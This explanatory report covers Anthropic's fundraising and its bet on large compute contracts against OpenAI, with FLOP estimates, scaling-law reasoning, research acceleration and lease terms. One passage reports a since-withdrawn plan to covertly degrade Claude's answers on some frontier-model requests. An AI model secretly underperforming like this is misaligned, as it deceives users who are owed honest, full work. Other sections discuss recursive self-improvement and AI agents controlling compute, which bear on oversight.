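# Anthropic's funding and the strategy of competing with OpenAI through large compute investment

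## The 2023 plan and what grew out of it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot, as a programming assistant and inside other companies' software. Its main rival is OpenAI, which started the commercial boom in AI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both companies need very large amounts of computing capacity to train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

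Anthropic has competed with OpenAI largely by raising money and spending it on computing capacity. In 2023 it sought up to $5 billion from investors. By November 2026 it had filed to sell shares to the public and had signed contracts that oblige it to pay about $900 billion, mostly for computing. It is unclear whether computing on this scale will give it a lasting lead over rivals, and whether a company with bills this large can still afford to slow down when its safety staff advise it to.

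The rivalry began inside OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI restructured in 2019 as a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft later that year. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, who also worked there, left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and nine colleagues went with them. VentureBeat reported that they purportedly left over differences about OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft deal.

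Anthropic presented itself as a safety research company whose work also had commercial value, and it needed outside money from the start. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led a first round of $124 million in May 2021, according to the research firm Sacra. A second round raised $580 million less than a year later, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt. Google then paid $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) described the deal in February 2023. The three investments gave Anthropic about $1 billion before the plan of spring 2023.

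### Compute, FLOPs and gigawatts

Compute is the industry's word for the chips, and the time on them, that a developer uses to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Many of the chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. Google and Amazon design their own chips for the same work, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Anthropic (2026) reported that it trains and runs Claude on all three.

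In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model predicts its training data well. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers for customers or the developer's own staff. The cost of a training run doesn't depend on how many people use the model, but the cost of inference rises with every question. Many chips can do either job, so a company short of compute has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

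The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating point operations, or FLOPs. *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024) defines a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A FLOP count is a total, and is easily confused with the operations per second that chip makers quote, which is a speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten.

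Figures for training compute usually exclude much of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI, which researches the future course of AI, counts only the final run that produces the model, not experiments. Including experiments can change which model used more compute. By Epoch's count, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but OpenAI probably used more compute overall to develop GPT-5, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

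Companies and their suppliers more often measure planned capacity in gigawatts, the electric power that the computers will draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Gigawatts do not convert to FLOPs at a fixed rate, because newer chips do more calculations per watt and a training run can last weeks or months. As a rough guide, Epoch AI estimated in an older projection that data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs.

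### The pitch deck

The TechCrunch article *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (6 April 2023) described a pitch deck (slides for possible investors) that Anthropic had prepared for its Series C funding round. According to the article, Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over the next two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries.

The plan centred on one model, with the working name "Claude-Next". Anthropic told investors that it would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day and would require $1 billion of spending over the next 18 months, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. As a Slashdot commenter pointed out, there was no agreed scale for measuring whether one model was ten times as capable as another, so investors could not check later whether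 Anthropic had met that target.

Anthropic gave firmer figures for hardware. It estimated that training the model would take on the order of 10²⁵ FLOPs, and implied that the company relied on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs". It also called the model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". This referred to constitutional AI, its training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a short list of written principles, so that people have to grade fewer of them.

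Anthropic expected customers to use the model for virtual assistants that could answer emails, do research and generate art and books. It wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". The deck also claimed that companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A cycle presumably runs from training one generation of models, through its release and sales, to training the next.

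The claim would be true only if a lead in one generation helped a company win the next by so much that no rival could later close the gap by spending more. Anthropic was raising money, and the claim gave investors a reason to pay at once. It could still be true, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason to want evidence from other sources. Judging whether the leaders did become uncatchable also requires evidence from 2025 and 2026.

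That spring, the large cloud companies were also limiting how much computing power they rented out, and VentureBeat relayed reports of long waits. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's machines and Anthropic had an alliance with Google, but a start-up without such a partner could have the money and still find no chips to rent.

### How large was 10²⁵ FLOPs?

The figure is easier to judge as a job for actual machines. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for such work in the early 2020s, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second. Chips in a large cluster lose much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. Then 10,000 of them together manage

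10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

and the whole run takes

10²⁵ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

With 30,000 chips at the same efficiency, it would take a month, so the project was demanding but feasible for a company with access to tens of thousands of GPUs. The final run alone would have cost far less than $1 billion. Ninety-three days on 10,000 chips is about 22 million chip-hours, or about $45 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Anthropic's later costs support this estimate. Dario Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at "a few $10M's", and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Anthropic must have wanted most of the $1 billion for other things, such as experiments, salaries and chips to serve customers.

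TechCrunch wrongly told its readers that 10²⁵ FLOPs was "several orders of magnitude larger than even the biggest models today". OpenAI had released GPT-4 three weeks earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about twice the figure in Anthropic's deck. Epoch based this estimate on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it "low-precision". But even if "several" means only two, TechCrunch's claim would require GPT-4 to have used at most 10²³ FLOPs, some 200 times less than the estimate. The claim would still be wrong if Anthropic wrote the slide before GPT-4 came out, because Google's Minerva, from June 2022, had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

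Anthropic was therefore planning to roughly match the training compute of OpenAI's newest model, a much less dramatic goal than the press described. The correction also makes the promised tenfold gain in capability harder to believe. If "today's most powerful AI" meant GPT-4, Anthropic was proposing a model ten times as capable with about half the training compute, and nearly all of the improvement would have needed to come from better methods. If the phrase meant the models of 2022, the promise was more plausible, and OpenAI had already achieved part of the gain.

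Anthropic reached the planned scale within a year. Epoch estimates that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. It inferred this from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch's own checks, but it also considers the model's compute similar to GPT-4's. Many others reached this scale too. Epoch has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOPs, including ones from the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and it estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 46 times the figure in the deck.

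Data centres also grew. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest could complete that many runs every month. At that rate, the 93-day job in the 2023 plan would take less than a day.

### What Anthropic raised afterwards

The round advertised in the deck raised $450 million, much less than $5 billion. The venture capital firm Spark Capital led this Series C, which Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023) dates to 23 May 2023. Anthropic announced that Google and the venture arms of Salesforce and Zoom also took part. Investors then valued Anthropic at nearly $5 billion, while Fast Company Middle East put OpenAI's value at around $27 billion.

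A few months later, Amazon and Google, which also rent out computers, promised Anthropic billions of dollars. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, Fortune (2023) reported, and Google announced another $2 billion in October, according to Forbes. With the Series C, these promises totaled up to $6.45 billion. On paper, Anthropic had passed its two-year target in under seven months, but the news site The Information put Amazon's firm commitment at that point at $1.25 billion. By April 2026 Amazon had invested $8 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and it then promised $5 billion more at once and up to $20 billion if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

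From 2025 Anthropic also raised very large sums from venture firms, investment funds and sovereign wealth funds. When it announced its Series E, which Sacra dates to March 2025, it listed more compute among the uses of the money. Six months later, in the Series F, Anthropic (2025) reported a valuation three times as high. When it announced its Series H in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five.

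The Series H also put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's, at a record $965 billion (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had been valued at $852 billion after raising $122 billion in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By early November Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation, new money included |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Series C | $450 million | nearly $5 billion |
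| September 2023 | Amazon | up to $4 billion | – |
| October 2023 | Google | $2 billion | – |
| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion on milestones | – |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion |

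Some of this money appears twice. The Series H includes $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The Series G includes part of an investment that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November 2025. On the day of that announcement, Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to The Information.

### From $5 billion to $900 billion

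In early November 2026, Anthropic twice amended its S-1, the registration document a company must file with the US securities regulator before it can sell shares to the public. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives a total of $895.4 billion in compute commitments, taken from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. The amendment of 10 November put purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If both totals cover the same types of contract, Anthropic's commitments grew by $5.5 billion in eight days, more than it had hoped to raise in two years under the 2023 plan.

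Anthropic's $900 billion in obligations is 180 times the $5 billion it planned to raise under the 2023 plan, but the obligations run for almost two decades and the plan covered two years. A yearly comparison is fairer. The plan called for $2.5 billion a year, and $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, or about 28 times as much. Even if Amazon pays for every milestone, the shareholder deals in the table total about $138 billion, counting Amazon's $5 billion only once. That is about 15% of the obligations, and Anthropic will have to find the rest from customers, lenders or further sales of shares.

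## Why AI developers expect more compute to bring an advantage

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, warned in an interview that a company that buys too little compute falls behind the frontier and has to turn customers away (Sozai's transcript, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). A developer could gain a lead by using more compute for training, research or serving customers, but some of these leads would last longer than others.

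### Training larger models

The case for larger training runs rests on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and compute increase together. Dario Amodei said at an early 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event that he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to recognise the pattern, in 2019 and 2020 (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). They measured it on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would continue for models costing up to $10 billion. A developer that trusts the curve can estimate how good a model will be before paying for the chips.

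Compute is only one of the inputs to AI progress. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a short list of basics. The list began with raw compute and also included the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a training goal that still works at very large scale. A company that bought ten times the chips but had no more data to train on should not expect the full gain.

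The gains also get more expensive. Amodei describes the returns as log-linear, which means that each *multiplication* of compute adds a fixed amount to performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50 on some test after $5 billion of training compute, and that every tenfold increase adds ten points:

| Training compute | Score | Cost of the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 40 | – |
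| $5 billion | 50 | $4.5 billion |
| $50 billion | 60 | $45 billion |
| $500 billion | 70 | $450 billion |

Doubling the compute adds three points on this scale, whatever the starting budget. Raising the budget from $5 billion to $6 billion adds 0.8 of a point, but raising it from $50 billion to $51 billion adds less than 0.09.

Researchers first established these laws for pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a second phase, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Amodei told Patel that the same pattern holds for reinforcement learning. He said that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose log-linearly with the length of training, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling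 law for reinforcement learning.

The public evidence covers mathematics contests, and the broader claim relies on Amodei's word. Contests are a favourable case because a program can check the answers. Amodei was less certain about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. A percentage score also can't rise in a straight line for ever, because it stops at 100. A log-linear trend within the tested range is weak evidence of what happens beyond it.

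Patel also raised an objection drawn from the computer scientist Rich Sutton: a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that there is a real puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, more than any person ever sees, but he guessed that it would not matter. If he is wrong, a rival with a better learning method could overtake developers that have far more chips.

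### What the next dollar buys

Amodei also sees a limit to what more compute can bring. Patel asked him why Anthropic would not put much more than half of its compute into research if progress was so fast. In reply, Amodei imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Raising the share for training from 50% to 70% would cost $20 billion and multiply its training compute by only 1.4, which adds about 1.5 points on the invented scale above. Amodei thought the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers, but said he was describing diminishing returns "after you're spending $50 billion a year".

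With log-linear returns, each additional dollar buys less than the last, but the gain never falls to zero. Amodei expects other uses of the money to become more valuable at roughly $50 billion, though the returns to compute don't change abruptly there. When he asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be "some gain". In the invented example, the gain is about five points, which is half the gain from the company's previous tenfold increase at more than twice the cost.

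A developer's lead over a rival depends on the ratio between their compute budgets. A developer with half its rival's training compute is three points behind whether the rival spends $5 billion or $50 billion, but catching up costs $2.5 billion in the first case and $25 billion in the second. This favours the leader because fewer companies can afford to close the gap as budgets grow.

Companies that follow the leader can match its models later for less money. Amodei said at the CFR event that the cost of producing a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs $50 billion today would cost $12.5 billion next year and about $3 billion the year after. Anthropic's 2023 claim that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch therefore does not follow from scaling laws. A larger training run gives a company a better model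 than its rivals for a while, but it has to keep outspending them to stay ahead.

A lead of only a few months may still be worth a great deal. Rao said that the returns to frontier intelligence are "extremely high", especially among business customers, and his interviewer described switching to each new model as soon as it came out. If customers want the best model available, a small difference in score could decide a large share of sales. Patel told Amodei that even after returns diminish, one more step in capability could be very valuable if it turns a competent worker into a genius.

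Sales in 2026 give this some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to others in the third quarter, and growth slowed. But revenue still rose 45% in three months. Customers evidently care which model is best, but they did not leave in large numbers when Anthropic's lead was in doubt.

### Research experiments and effective compute

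AI developers use compute to find better training methods as well as to train the final model. Researchers typically try a change, such as a different way of filtering the data, on a small model and compare the result with an unchanged model. Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the promising ones need bigger and more expensive trials. A developer with more compute can run more trials at once and test more of them at a realistic size.

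Successful changes reduce the compute needed for a given result. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained how the company counts them in the video it made for investors before it went public. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged "recursive-self-improvement"*, published extracts. Anthropic tracks "total effective compute", which is its physical capacity multiplied by the "compute multipliers" it has discovered:

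effective compute = physical compute × multipliers.

In Brown's example, a model takes 100 units of compute to train. If researchers find a fourfold multiplier, the company can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Brown added that multipliers stack, so a fourfold gain and a later twofold gain would make an eightfold gain. This works when the two changes save compute in different places, but the second adds little if both remove the same waste. Brown gave the fourfold figure as an illustration, not as something Anthropic had achieved.

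Across the industry, better methods probably contribute more than extra spending. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI* cites a Google DeepMind breakdown in which hardware improves by about 1.5 times a year, investment grows by about 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency grows by at least three times. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11 times a year. A developer that found no new methods for a year would need to triple its budget to compensate, on top of matching its rivals' spending increases.

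Multipliers can also reduce the advantage of the company with the most chips. A rival with a quarter of Anthropic's capacity and a fourfold multiplier that Anthropic lacks would have the same effective compute. Whether research compute helps the largest buyers therefore depends on whether more compute leads to more discoveries and whether the company that makes a discovery can keep it from rivals.

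### Do multipliers stay private?

There are historical reasons to doubt this. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design that current frontier models use, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. At the CFR event, Amodei called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "just another data point on the cost reduction curve". He argued that its low training costs fit the general trend, and that the new development was a Chinese company being able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the American leaders. Amodei meant this as a defence of scaling laws, but it also implies that a company outside the leading group could find or copy the methods it needed. Patel later told him that very few technologies seem to spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms.

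Anthropic tries hard to keep its methods secret. In autumn 2026 it let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

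In June 2026 Anthropic went further. In the technical document released with its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it disclosed that it would covertly make Claude less effective at certain requests about building frontier models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development, though the measure would also have held back competitors. Willison reported that researchers protested and Anthropic withdrew the policy.

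This behaviour is good evidence that Anthropic thinks its methods are valuable and that rivals do not yet have all of them. It is weaker evidence of how long that will last. The size of the lead depends heavily on how quickly rivals learn the methods. As a rough calculation, suppose that a leader makes its training four times as efficient every year, and that its rivals discover nothing themselves but learn each method six months late. The leader's training then stays twice as efficient as its rivals', an advantage worth three points on the invented scale. If methods leak after three months, the factor is about 1.4. The advantage is smaller still if rivals make their own discoveries. Secrets can therefore sustain a lead only if the leader keeps finding new ones.

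### Serving customers

The third use brings in money directly. A developer with no spare chips cannot sell any more answers, however good its model is. In Amodei's hypothetical company, $50 billion of inference compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that rate, the company loses $3 billion in sales for each $1 billion of compute it lacks to meet demand, and those customers may go to a rival.

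Anthropic deliberately gives up some of these sales so that its own employees can use its models. Rao said the company could earn billions of dollars by selling the compute they use. Anthropic considers this internal use more valuable in the long run because it speeds up model development and the search for further multipliers.

Efficiency gains from research also let the same chips serve more customers. Rao said that each successive version of Claude Opus had processed text more efficiently than the last, sometimes by a multiple. These gains also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model on practice tasks and scoring the results. Anthropic can also use several families of chips, which gives it more sources of capacity. Brown said that getting Claude running on a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Claude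 Mythos had done it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help.

More capacity to serve customers probably gives a developer an advantage, but only while demand exceeds supply. Once every developer can serve all its customers, extra inference chips sit idle or go to research.

### The feedback argument

Developers expect the three uses of compute to reinforce one another. They expect a better model to attract customers, whose payments buy more compute for larger training runs and more experiments, which lead to a still better model. This cycle could make a leader impossible to catch, which none of the three uses explains on its own.

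Amodei used part of this argument to explain to Patel why no developer devotes all its compute to training. He said a company that did so would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or make deals for next year's compute. A company that only served customers would soon have an outdated model and no demand. Anthropic's early growth is consistent with this argument. Its revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to an annual rate of $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025.

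However, if each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute, the loop can fund itself from sales only if each step also brings in roughly ten times as much revenue. In Amodei's example, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, which leaves a profit of $2 billion. The next model costs $10 billion, so the company has to raise the other $8 billion from investors or lenders, who must believe that it will be profitable too. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has acknowledged that AI revenues do not yet sustain the industry's capital spending, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

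Developers already use their models to do AI research, and better models could find better methods, which make still better models. This loop is shorter than the one that runs through customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls the last stage "closing the loop", when AI agents can build and train models themselves. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for an AI system designing and developing its own successor. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Brown told investors that Claude would eventually discover compute multipliers entirely by itself.

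In this version, an early lead could grow because the company with the best model would make the fastest progress, especially as it can use models internally before releasing them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, accepted this logic when he criticised Anthropic in June 2026. He argued that if Anthropic really wanted to slow self-improvement, it should bar itself from using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it.

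However, Amodei said that if AI models can produce other models by themselves, that ability could spread throughout the economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage. He thought this was a long way off.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

The direct evidence now available on the shorter loop is mixed. The strongest support comes from METR's assessment. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning, and METR wrote that a lot of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

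The result is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and when AI research by AI, rather than more compute, plausibly explains the difference. In the November amendment to its S-1, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach this threshold, based on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, but maintained that no existing model had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The estimate of two, with a range of 1.3 to three, is too uncertain to show who is right.

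Anthropic had reasons both to play up the speed-up and to play it down. Investors might pay more for a company close to self-improvement, as sceptics noted in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing. But Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had once failed to notice a large acceleration in time and might do so again, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

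Google's evidence is less favourable to the loop. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the work, and people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google credited Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more compute and more organisational investment.

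A month later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that he had also said AI agents controlled part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models, but that a complete loop was still far off. Google did not disclose how much compute the agents controlled or how much of the recent gains came from automated research.

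Both statements can be true. AI may help with many steps without making the whole process much faster, and Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by the time of the interview. Still, the October report dealt specifically with the speed of research, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figures and was explaining his own lab's success. Google's experience should lower confidence that METR's result for Anthropic holds across the industry.

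Even a real doubling of a developer's pace of discovery might not widen its lead, because its rivals can use AI too. In the earlier calculation, a leader that doubled its pace would become 16 times as efficient each year instead of four times. With a six-month delay, its advantage would rise from a factor of two to a factor of four, but only if its rivals gained nothing from AI. OpenAI already uses AI heavily. In an OpenAI chart that Willison described, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, which would be $150,000 per person over 250 working days.

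### Is compute or talent the limit?

An AI company's spending on chips buys progress more directly when research is limited by the compute available for testing ideas. If good ideas are scarce instead, a rival with better researchers and fewer chips can keep up.

Anthropic leans towards the view that more compute brings an advantage. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so the speed of progress depends mainly on how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. AI has greatly reduced the human labour this requires. Anthropic regularly asks new versions of Claude to speed up a program that trains a small model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it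 four times as fast.

People still choose the goals in most of this work, and choosing well may be the harder part. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had led a session with Claude in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier. The result shows that models are getting better at such choices. It does not show that they have better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement.

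Another Anthropic experiment suggests that compute becomes the limit when a method has to work on full-size models. Anthropic gave AI agents the open safety research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But they experimented on small models, and their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Finding one that works at that size would take much more expensive tests.

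Anthropic's productivity figures are consistent with the idea that compute limits AI research. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that using Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain and the second is somewhat high. Some months later, when models were better, METR estimated that actual progress was only about twice as fast. Something other than the labour of writing code and running experiments must be holding research back. Compute is an obvious candidate, as are slow human review and a shortage of good ideas.

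According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, which is evidence that none of these has been a hard limit so far. A clean test would hold a laboratory's compute fixed while its staff got better AI tools. Anthropic was adding compute as fast as it could during the same months, so its record can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better tools.

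## What a multi-year compute contract obliges the buyer to do

Anthropic rents most of the capacity it adds. The trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

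The terms of each contract determine how much of this Anthropic must pay if its plans change. Anthropic disclosed many of these terms in the S-1 it published on 26 October 2026 and in the November amendments, but blacked out others. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the price of a "pod" of linked chips among the hidden items. Outsiders can often see a contract's total cost but not how much computing it buys.

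### From reservation to payment

Anthropic reserves compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub, because finding a site, connecting the power and installing the chips take time. The supplier then delivers the capacity in blocks, called tranches, as each becomes ready.

Payment mostly follows delivery, so the buyer owes little at first. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, by the newsletter writer Sean (2026), reports that Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025 but the spending period began only a year later. Anthropic signed with Amazon in April 2026, and that spending period began in May. *Anthropic, Amended*, a close reading of the filing by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), lists Anthropic's longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and others as $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in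 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that have yet to start.

The buyer's main obligation is to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. In a hypothetical case, a developer commits to spend at least $10 billion but uses only $7 billion of computing. Under terms like those Anthropic has with Google and Amazon, it would pay the missing $3 billion as a "true-up", subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Because it owes the $10 billion anyway, using the remaining capacity costs it nothing extra. A developer with weak demand therefore has a strong incentive to use that capacity for research or for sales at lower prices.

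*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. A fall in demand for Claude does not release Anthropic from any of the three contracts. It can, however, cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement covering capacity that Microsoft never delivered. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, so this right may prove useful.

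### Cloud services, chips and buildings

In a cloud contract, the supplier owns the chips, houses them, powers them and replaces the ones that fail. Anthropic pays to use the chips. If the data center is finished late, the supplier has to handle the delay.

Under an equipment lease, Anthropic rents a particular set of chips for a fixed term and arranges separately for a building, electricity and staff. Its largest such deal is with Broadcom, whose leases total $161.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). The leases run for five years with quarterly payments, and Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash.

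A building lease provides space and power but no chips, and it lasts much longer. Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that TeraWulf, a data centre operator, has recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. Some of Anthropic's contracts for dedicated power and data centres also have initial terms of 20 years. Global Data Center Hub reports that these contracts raise the price every year, include take-or-pay payments and put no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic has to cover. Some of the planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, so Anthropic bears the risk of higher gas prices.

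A 20-year power contract lasts as long as four consecutive five-year chip leases. Anthropic can decide in 2032 that it wants fewer chips, but it will still owe money for the electricity supply and the building until the late 2040s unless it finds someone to take them over. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a contract to buy power held by another company, which hosts computers in the US. Anthropic would pay this only if that company did not.

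### What a gigawatt costs

Suppliers announce capacity in gigawatts, while the S-1 gives dollar amounts, so comparing the two requires a price per gigawatt. Amodei puts it at roughly $10–15 billion a year. Electricity would account for about $0.5 billion of that, assuming one gigawatt runs all year, using 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours at 6 cents each. The rest pays for chips, buildings, staff, borrowing and the supplier's profit.

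SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns Elon Musk's AI business, forecasts revenue of $300–500 billion from AI computing once 10 gigawatts are running, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese portal 凤凰网 in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). That is $30–50 billion per gigawatt. If SpaceX means revenue per year, its price is about three times Amodei's. If it means the total from three-year contracts, the price is $10–17 billion a year, which agrees with Amodei's. The article gives no period, and SpaceX has an interest in a large number, so the forecast is a weak check on Amodei's estimate.

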